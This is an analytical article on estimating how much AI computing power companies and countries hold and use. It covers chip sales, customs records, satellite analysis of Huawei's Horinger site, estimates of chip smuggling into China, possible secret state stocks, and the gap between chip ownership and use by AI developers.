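xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns, is in the table because Epoch AI could estimate its holdings from its data centres in Memphis. "Everyone else" includes dozens of neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group. Tesla is one of the few members to have published a figure, 120,000 H100e.

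The size of the "Other" category depends on every other entry in the table. On 15 April 2026, nine days after releasing the data, Epoch AI (2026) announced that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The mistake added about 1 million H100e to that category and to the world total. This was about 5% of the total, but it made "Other" at least a quarter too large and every listed owner's share too small. Correcting a total that is 5% too high raises a combined share of 70% to nearly 74%.

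This was a bookkeeping error in open data, not a case of anyone hiding anything, and a 90% interval doesn't account for such errors. Anyone using the residual to estimate, say, how much compute smaller countries hold should treat it as much less certain than the figures for the large companies.

Epoch AI explains that the intervals for two large companies may overlap even though their ranking is fairly secure, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia chips. If that total is too high, both estimates are too high.

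Timing is a smaller problem. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, weeks or months before anyone switches them on, so an owner's latest purchases may not be running yet. On the other hand, the ownership figures leave out Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. A lag of a few months can matter because sales are growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with about 2 million H100e of computing power, equal to half of Google's TPU stock nine months earlier.

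### Counting chips at the border

Analysts can also trace chips through customs records, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips and most chips used elsewhere have to be exported from there. In October 2026 Epoch AI released its Chip Imports data, which combine customs records from around the world with figures for domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

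*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), gives a higher US share of 78% for the first half of 2026. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips supply 10% of the compute, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Comparing countries by chip count would therefore nearly double China's apparent share.

The 72% for the United States does not confirm the hyperscalers' 71%, because the two figures measure different things. Chip Owners assigns each chip to the company that controls it, while Chip Imports assigns it to the country where it is located. Chips in a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia therefore count towards the 71% but not the 72%, and chips in a CoreWeave data centre in Texas count only towards the 72%.

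Analysts can use customs data to check national totals without guessing about Nvidia's customers. But trade statistics classify goods by broad category, so analysts still have to work out which chips a shipment contained. The exporting and importing countries may also record different amounts for the same trade. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate of China's chips could therefore differ by billions of dollars depending on which country's records the analyst used.

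### Looking at a single site

Analysts can also use satellite images to estimate a data centre's computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) relied mainly on commercial satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites found so far in China.

Cottier and Bye began with cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof limit how much power the computers below can draw. Horinger has three zones with almost identical buildings, but Cottier and Bye left out those in the north zone because they have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. Four finished buildings remained, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

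Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* next assesses which buildings were running. It looks for water vapour above the cooling towers, coloured "ghosts" that appear around the fans in satellite images when the blades are moving, and, at one building, cars parked outside. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. For the fourth, it uses a local government announcement that a completion filing had gone through around 23 September 2026. It allows three more months for installing servers and expects the building to open in late December.

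The power estimate also has to allow for empty racks. Epoch AI applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which lowers the estimate for the three working buildings to 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye then assume that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened, which gives roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and the site totals 81,000 H100e.

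Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which is between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Horinger's true capacity could be less than half the central estimate or almost three quarters above it, but Colossus 2 would still be larger.

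Satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on companies disclosing anything, which is particularly valuable in China. But Cottier and Bye's estimate from such images is only partly independent of the sales data. The images don't show which chips are inside a building, so the pair took the mix of chips from Epoch AI's own figures for Huawei's sales. The ownership figures for xAI and Amazon in turn rely on estimates of their sites.

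Site analysis is also too slow to produce a national total. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Chinese companies hold between one and two million H100e, most of that computing power must be in places that nobody has yet measured this way.

### Why China has three different shares

China's share of world AI compute is just over 5% in the first release of Chip Owners and about 10% in Chip Imports. It is about 15% in a dataset of AI supercomputers that researchers released in 2025 and that Epoch AI now maintains. The three figures are less contradictory than they look:

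| | Chip Owners, first release | Chip Imports | Supercomputer dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Chips sold up to end of 2025 | 2022 to mid-2026 | Clusters as of March 2025 |
| What counts as China's | Official purchases by Chinese companies | Chips that ended up in China | Known clusters in China |
| Coverage | Leading chips from five large designers | Trade records plus domestic production | 10–20% of world AI supercomputer performance |
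| Chinese-made chips | Included | Included | Included if in a known cluster |
| Smuggled chips | Excluded | Included as far as they appear in trade records | Included if in a known cluster |
| China's share | Just over 5% | About 10% | About 15% |

The lowest figure is easy to reproduce by adding up chip sales. For 2025, You and colleagues estimate that Huawei sold about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, equal to 460,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and 200,000 of the slower 910Bs, equal to 70,000 H100e. Together these come to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Huawei's 2024 sales add about 180,000 and official purchases from Nvidia since 2022 add roughly 400,000, while AMD's sales to China were small. The total is about 1.1 million H100e, or 5.5% of 20 million.

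Both figures include domestic chips, so these cannot explain the difference between 5% and 10%. Smuggled chips probably explain most of it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Adding these raises China's holdings to nearly 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world total. The total stays the same because Nvidia had already sold the chips and Epoch AI had counted them under "Other". The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate would put China's share at about 7% and 14%. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to Chip Owners as a separate category on 30 April 2026.

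This explanation works only if the customs figures include many of the smuggled chips. The Malaysian case suggests they can, since Chinese officials recorded servers that Malaysian officials apparently did not. The periods also differ by six months, and Chip Imports would count foreign-owned chips in China, but neither difference seems likely to matter as much.

The 15% figure is older, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over time. The figure also comes from a sample. The dataset's creators consider the distribution between countries broadly representative, but they found that coverage varied by company, sector and type of hardware. Fairly small differences in coverage could produce the gap. For example, if China's true share were 9% and the dataset included 25% of Chinese capacity but 14% of everyone else's, it would cover 15% of the world total and show China's share as 15%.

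Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, treat the figures for China as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden. This is right for China's amount of compute but not necessarily for its share of the world total, because a dataset that misses most clusters everywhere can understate the amount and still overstate the share.

For the end of 2025, the best-supported estimate of China's share is 9% or 10%. Chip Owners with smuggled chips and Chip Imports agree, which is some reassurance, but less than if they came from different organisations. Both also rely on an estimate of Huawei's output, so an error there could bias them in the same direction. None of the three shares attributes to China the chips that its companies rent in data centres abroad.

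## How many chips the records miss

Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's estimated computing power and are by far the least certain part of that estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, puts the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with a little over two times for a typical estimate of chip sales. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

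### Two cases and ten small ones

The estimate starts from twelve alleged cases taken from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two of the cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that computing power.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a single intermediary. To convert this to computing power, Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model equivalent to about 2.5 H100e each. This gives 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The same number of H100s would be only 80,000 H100e.

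The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China, though it also says that most of the intermediary's orders ended up there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) argues that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, is unlikely to have installed all the servers in Thailand. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and the whole country has only a few hundred.

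Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The missing 50,000, which Epoch AI estimates at 111,000 H100e, are the second large entry on the list.

This case has become harder to judge since April. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, on 23 November 2026, but the listing doesn't establish how many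 chips are missing.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total. That holds only if the allegations are accurate and the chips arrived. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China and only half of Supermicro's did, the known schemes add up to about 100,000 H100e. The figure could also be higher. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That would be more than all twelve cases combined, although nobody has established how much those shipments overlap with the twelve cases.

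### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's first model, which it calls the diversion estimate, scales up from the list. In simplified form,

smuggled total = alleged quantity × share that is true and reached China ÷ share detected.

The model counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion for Supermicro, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. The midpoints are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the ten smaller cases add 30,000. To allow for inaccurate reporting in general, the model multiplies the sum by a factor with a median of 80%, which reduces it from 191,000 to 153,000. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000.

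That calculation uses only middle values. In Epoch AI's full simulation, the median was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it for AI chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% after looking at detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it depends on how much of the trade goes through large repeat offenders, which is also unknown.

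Epoch AI gives two different ranges for this rate. The main text has 10% to 80%, and a footnote has 10% to 60%. Applied to the 153,000 H100e above, the rates give:

| Detection rate | Smuggled total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

So the discrepancy affects the bottom of the range but not the top. The footnote probably describes the model as Epoch AI ran it, because the median it gives, 24.5%, is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%. The median would equal the geometric mean in a lognormal distribution, which Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. For 10% and 80%, the median would be 28%.

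### Counting the sellers

The second model, the resale model, starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then allows for chips that never pass through this market. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Sellers described orders of a few hundred chips, and in one case 2,000.

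For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives 117,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total is about 143,000. A few very large sellers could make it much higher. The Financial Times reported sales of over $1 billion between April and July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and one seller accounted for almost $400 million of those sales. Epoch AI raised the ceiling on sales per seller for those months. Its model's median for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

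Epoch AI then averaged the random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because it is based on specific quantities in indictments. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging such distributions pushes up the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, so the combined range starts at 290,000, above the lower bound of either model. That would be justified if the two models' errors were independent, but both rely partly on the same press coverage, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips the Financial Times found on sale came from the Supermicro case. A lower bound nearer 200,000 would be safer.

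### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulates two routes, small orders through resellers and large orders by cloud companies, and gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. The CNAS team also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s in total. The team called these data "patchy and likely unreliable", since a seller can advertise chips it does not have and two sellers can advertise the same ones.

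ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. In the table, 90% intervals are in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
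| H100e, both years | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing power is 54% higher because it assumes that more of them were B200s and similar models. Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would therefore leave a sizeable error in the estimate of computing power unless it also listed the models.

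The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence because they share a source. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from CNAS. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is also probably too narrow, since its median rose 30% from 240,000 H100e when a single case, the Supermicro charges, became public.

### The effect on China's total

Epoch AI describes the alleged cases, at nearly 300,000 H100e, as a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home. That implies a base of about 1.2 million H100e. China's total then depends heavily on which smuggling estimate is right:

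| Estimate | Smuggled, H100e | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The high total is almost twice the low one. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China's legal imports is much narrower, at 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, so smuggling adds several times as much uncertainty to the national total as legal purchases do.

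Smuggling also changes the figures for other owners, because most smuggled chips are already counted among the 3 to 4 million H100e that belong to no identified large owner. Reassigning 660,000 H100e to China leaves roughly 2.3 to 3.3 million for all smaller owners elsewhere combined. Reassigning 1.6 million would take 40% to 50% of the category. That is possible, but there is some reason to doubt the high estimate, because it would leave much less for the dozens of rental companies, laboratories and government projects that are supposed to be in the category.

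A second ChinaTalk article offers a partial check by working backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models. Both articles arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. But that total includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, and demand for computing power is the same whether a chip was smuggled or rented. If the estimate of rented chips is too high, the smuggling estimate could be too low by the same amount and the totals would still match.

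The other figure comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the speech meant 16-bit operations, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, between the low and middle totals. If it meant 8-bit operations, the figure equals only 0.8 million, less than China's known legal and domestic supply, so the speech probably meant 16-bit operations. The figure may still leave out smuggled chips, since their owners have little reason to report them.

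### Two countries' records of one trade

Analysts can compare two countries' customs records of the same trade, known as mirror trade data. These records do not depend on prosecutors or journalists. In the Malaysian case that Juniewicz examined, China recorded $3.8 billion over two years and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion, a gap of $3.2 billion.

In one alleged case, H100s cost $25,000 each. In another, the Supermicro case, the implied price was about $17,700 per H100e, because newer chips offer more speed per dollar. At these prices, the gap would represent 130,000 to 180,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of AI servers, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. A single route of that size is consistent with the median, but also with a total half or twice the median.

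There are several innocent reasons why the two records might differ:

- **Country of origin.** An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it is sending them. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can be Malaysian in China's records and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.
- **Broad categories.** The customs code for servers also covers ordinary ones, which anyone may sell to China.
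- **Legal AI servers.** China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and the trade figures cover part of that period.
- **Valuation and timing.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods may leave in one year and arrive in the next. These differences are normally much too small to explain a sixfold gap.

The origin rule can also hide smuggling from a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese trade records. If a company ships a server made in Taiwan to Malaysia and then on to China, Chinese customs should record it as Taiwanese, so it would be missing from the $3.8 billion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. It attributes the discrepancy to goods that pass through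 other countries. That explains the mismatch but does not show that the goods were restricted.

Unit prices help identify AI servers. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. If an ordinary server costs $20,000 and an AI server costs $450,000, 88% of the servers would have to be AI servers for the average to reach $400,000. High prices are therefore strong evidence of AI chips, but they don't show whether the chips were licensed, because licensed chips have similar prices.

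Licensed sales seem too small to account for the 2026 trade. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious Southeast Asian trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, the main chips the United States has licensed for China since December 2025, had entered the mainland by November. At around $30,000 each, these would be worth $1.2 billion. At the Supermicro price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for the previous two years combined. That is a rough upper figure for $11 billion of trade, since some of the servers may be ordinary and not all of them went directly to China.

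Rising shipments to Malaysia are weaker evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia received enough equipment to supply a large smuggling trade, but it was also building data centres, and Taiwan's figures do not show where the machines went next.

Seizures and individual shipping records give much smaller numbers. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). A second seizure in October was worth US$12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments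 worth $13.4 million, about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. It also found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases. These are some of the best-documented cases, but adding them up would miss almost the whole trade. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

### Whether 1.5 gigawatts is plausible

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) gives a much larger figure. It reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure is based on a commercial database that tracks chips from production to destination.

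Comparing this with Epoch AI's range requires an assumption about power per chip, and the answer varies nearly fourfold:

| Assumption | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s, at CoreWeave's 2024 rate of 1,472 watts | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Supermicro mix, at 1,250 watts | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |
| All B200s, at 1,000 watts for the chip alone | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |

The first two rows include the power for the rest of the server. The second row is Grunewald's 100 megawatts divided by Epoch AI's 80,000 chips. The last row matches the "up to 1.5 million" chips in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

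The last row can be ruled out for the end of 2025, because it would use up all the chips without an identified large owner. The first row is inside Epoch AI's 90% interval and the second is above it. Epoch AI stopped counting in December 2025, while Patel and colleagues gave no dates and were writing eleven months later. Adding the 620,000 H100e that $11 billion might have bought in 2026 to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives almost 1.3 million, which is between the first two rows. So 1.5 gigawatts is plausible as a running total to late 2026. It could be right for the end of 2025 only if Epoch AI's median is too low by at least a third.

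This comparison shows that the two sources need not contradict each other, but it cannot confirm the 1.5 gigawatts, since the $11 billion comes from the same research firm.

### Production that nobody counted

Smuggled Nvidia chips at least appear in Nvidia's sales. Chips from an uncounted producer would be missing from the world total as well.

Part of this gap arises because Epoch AI's sales data cover just five large designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. ChinaTalk adds nine smaller Chinese designers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. Together they had sold about 200,000 H100e, almost a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The information comes largely from company reports and should improve when several of the firms publish prospectuses for their planned public share sales.

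A known factory can also make chips for a customer it has not correctly identified. CNAS counts Huawei chips made by TSMC among China's sources of computing power, even though US controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC. US authorities were investigating how the chips came to be made. In such cases, the factory's production total is correct, but some of its output is recorded under the wrong owner. Comparing a registry with the total would not reveal the error, so someone would have to match the chip designs to the companies that ordered them.

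A chip factory would be harder to hide than a chip order because it needs specialised machines from a few suppliers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of chip plants would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from US companies. Analysts can use those companies' sales records to set an upper limit on how many silicon wafers a plant could process. The plant may produce far fewer finished AI chips than that limit suggests, because many chips on a wafer can be defective and each working one needs scarce high-speed memory.

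ChinaTalk estimates China's domestic output at 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. If that interval is sound, known producers could have made about 200,000 H100e more than the estimate. Any output from an unidentified producer would add to that, but the producer would have to compete for the same equipment and memory.

### Secret state holdings

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many AI chips governments hold in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to look for hidden chips: supply-chain tracing, mandatory reports, intelligence, public sources, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Chip supply and electricity also give a rough upper limit on the size of a secret stock.

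If a state bought its chips through ordinary companies, the sales figures already include them under another owner. For China, most of any secret stock would come from domestic production or smuggling, so it would overlap with the estimates above. A separate allowance for military chips could count the same chips twice.

At CoreWeave's 2024 rate of power per chip, 10,000 H100s need about 15 megawatts and 100,000 need about 150. The three working buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus use an estimated 170 megawatts, so a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would need almost as much power as a site that outsiders have already found and measured. A cluster of 10,000 could pass for an ordinary data centre, especially on a military base that already drew that much power.

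A large state could plausibly hide tens of thousands of H100e in a few buildings. Hiding 300,000 in clusters of 10,000 would take thirty sites and involve many more suppliers and staff who might talk. The scattered chips would also be much less useful for training one large model. A hidden stock of one million H100e is hard to reconcile with the production figures for any country except the United States. An error of 30,000 H100e would change the middle estimate for China by less than 2%, but it could matter a great deal to someone assessing a single military programme.

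## Who uses the chips, as opposed to who owns them

OpenAI probably had more computing power available at the end of 2025 than any other AI developer, but it owned almost none of it and rented chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owned nearly three times as much computing power as OpenAI rented, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could use only about a third of Google's holdings. Judging DeepMind by those holdings would therefore overstate the computing power available to it.

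Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of use for five American developers in December 2025. The table sets them beside what each developer or its parent company owned:

| Developer | Owned, H100e | Used, H100e | 90% interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million (Google) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
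| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million (Meta) | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.55 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

"Used" here means the chips are running and available to the developer for research, training or inference. Epoch AI does not estimate how much of the time they sit idle.

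If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind. OpenAI was almost certainly ahead of SpaceXAI, because their intervals are far apart.

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the time, assuming that chips take three months to install. The five therefore had a little under 40% of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, image and video generation, and recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media users.

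### Estimating use from power, spending and budgets

OpenAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it has published its total capacity, but as electrical power rather than a number of chips. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chip counts. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation.

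The computing power per megawatt depends on the mix of chips, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which comes to about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building equipment, which would mean fewer chips.

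Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At typical rental prices, that spending implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The spending method will probably become less reliable. From October 2026 Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. In August 2025 long-term rental of a GB300, then one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost just under $4 an hour. An analyst who applied the 2025 price to the 2026 contract would estimate that Google gets nearly three times as many chips as it does.

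The main source for Anthropic is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for more error here because OpenAI was guessing about a rival and had a reason to make it look small. Reported spending suggests an even lower figure. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the memo's figure for Anthropic is about 74% of OpenAI's power capacity. Scaling OpenAI's fleet by the ratio of their spending would give Anthropic only about 730,000 H100e.

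The higher figure is more believable. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at two Amazon campuses alone, and it also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. A year's spending also understates the year-end size of a fleet that grew quickly in the last few months.

Amazon reported that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would mean that Anthropic used about 58% of them. But 1.4 million is well below the 2 to 3 million that You and colleagues gave for Trainium2 production. Chips waiting for installation might explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

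DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are harder, because no contract separates them from their parent companies. Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models took up 35% of the cloud half, mostly answering requests from business customers, and that DeepMind had 57% of the other half:

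0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applied to 3.42 million, this gives just under 1.6 million H100e.

The two DeepMind percentages are mostly guesswork, and the evidence conflicts. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's computing power went to training at DeepMind. If that is right and Cloud takes half, only 10% is left for Google's consumer chatbot, advertising, search, maps and everything else, which seems too little. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind's share runs from 32% to 67%.

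The share can also change much faster than Google can buy chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes Google's researchers waiting for capacity that outside customers haven't taken. It also cites the view that who gets chips inside the company depends more on managers' seniority than on cost.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Epoch AI assumes that about 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running and that its AI laboratory had 52% of those, with perhaps another 90,000 rented from outside. The 52% figure is based partly on industry analysts' remarks in a podcast. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that spending includes things other than AI, so the statement sets no firm limit on the laboratory's share.

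### Leases, shared sites and borrowed models

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted, in guidance for a licensing scheme it has since dropped, that different parties may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips, control access to the software and use the computing power. A registry with a single "owner" field would record only one of these parties.

The Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee shows how much ownership records can leave out. SpaceX owns it, and SpaceXAI was its only user until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The deal transferred the use of about 280,000 H100e from one leading developer to another without changing who owned the chips. By the middle of the year, SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e, of which SpaceXAI had the use of at most about 1.1 million. Google's contract covers about another 280,000 from October.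 Google, probably the largest owner of AI chips in the world, has therefore contracted to rent chips from a company with less than a third of its holdings, while renting out its own TPUs to Anthropic.

An exclusive lease is equivalent to ownership when estimating what a developer can do today. A forecast also depends on the length of the lease and the owner's right to end it. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical, and most forecasts of AI capability cover a shorter period than that. A developer that rents by the month might have far less computing power in a year.

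Joint ventures add a bookkeeping problem. Suppose two companies each own half of a site with 100,000 H100e, and one rents the other's half, so it uses all of the capacity. If both partners report the whole site, the registry counts 200,000 H100e. The registry needs to record each partner's share and, separately, who uses the capacity.

It can be unclear who counts as the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers, which may take up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI leaves this out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for it and can't switch it to research. Epoch AI does count the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Anthropic's models to their customers, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

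Both choices follow the companies' accounts, but they make the two developers harder to compare. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI has 46% more computing power than Anthropic. Leaving out cloud partners' services for both would raise the lead to about 63%, and including them for both could raise it to about 83%. Leaving them out is better for estimating capacity for research and training, since a developer can move its own chips between serving customers and building its next model. They should be included when estimating all the work a company's models do.

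### Four ways to assign a chip to a country

The same difficulty arises for countries, and it is more complicated because governments have power over chips that their companies neither own nor use. If a Singaporean company owns 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese AI developer, it is unclear which country's total should include them.

| How to assign the chips | Country | What the total is useful for |
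|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Malaysia | Electricity demand, and what local law can reach |
| Where the owner is based | Singapore | Who invested, and who chooses the next tenant |
| Where the user is based | China | What a country's companies can do with AI now |
| Who can cut them off | The United States, Malaysia and Singapore | Whether the user can rely on them in a dispute |

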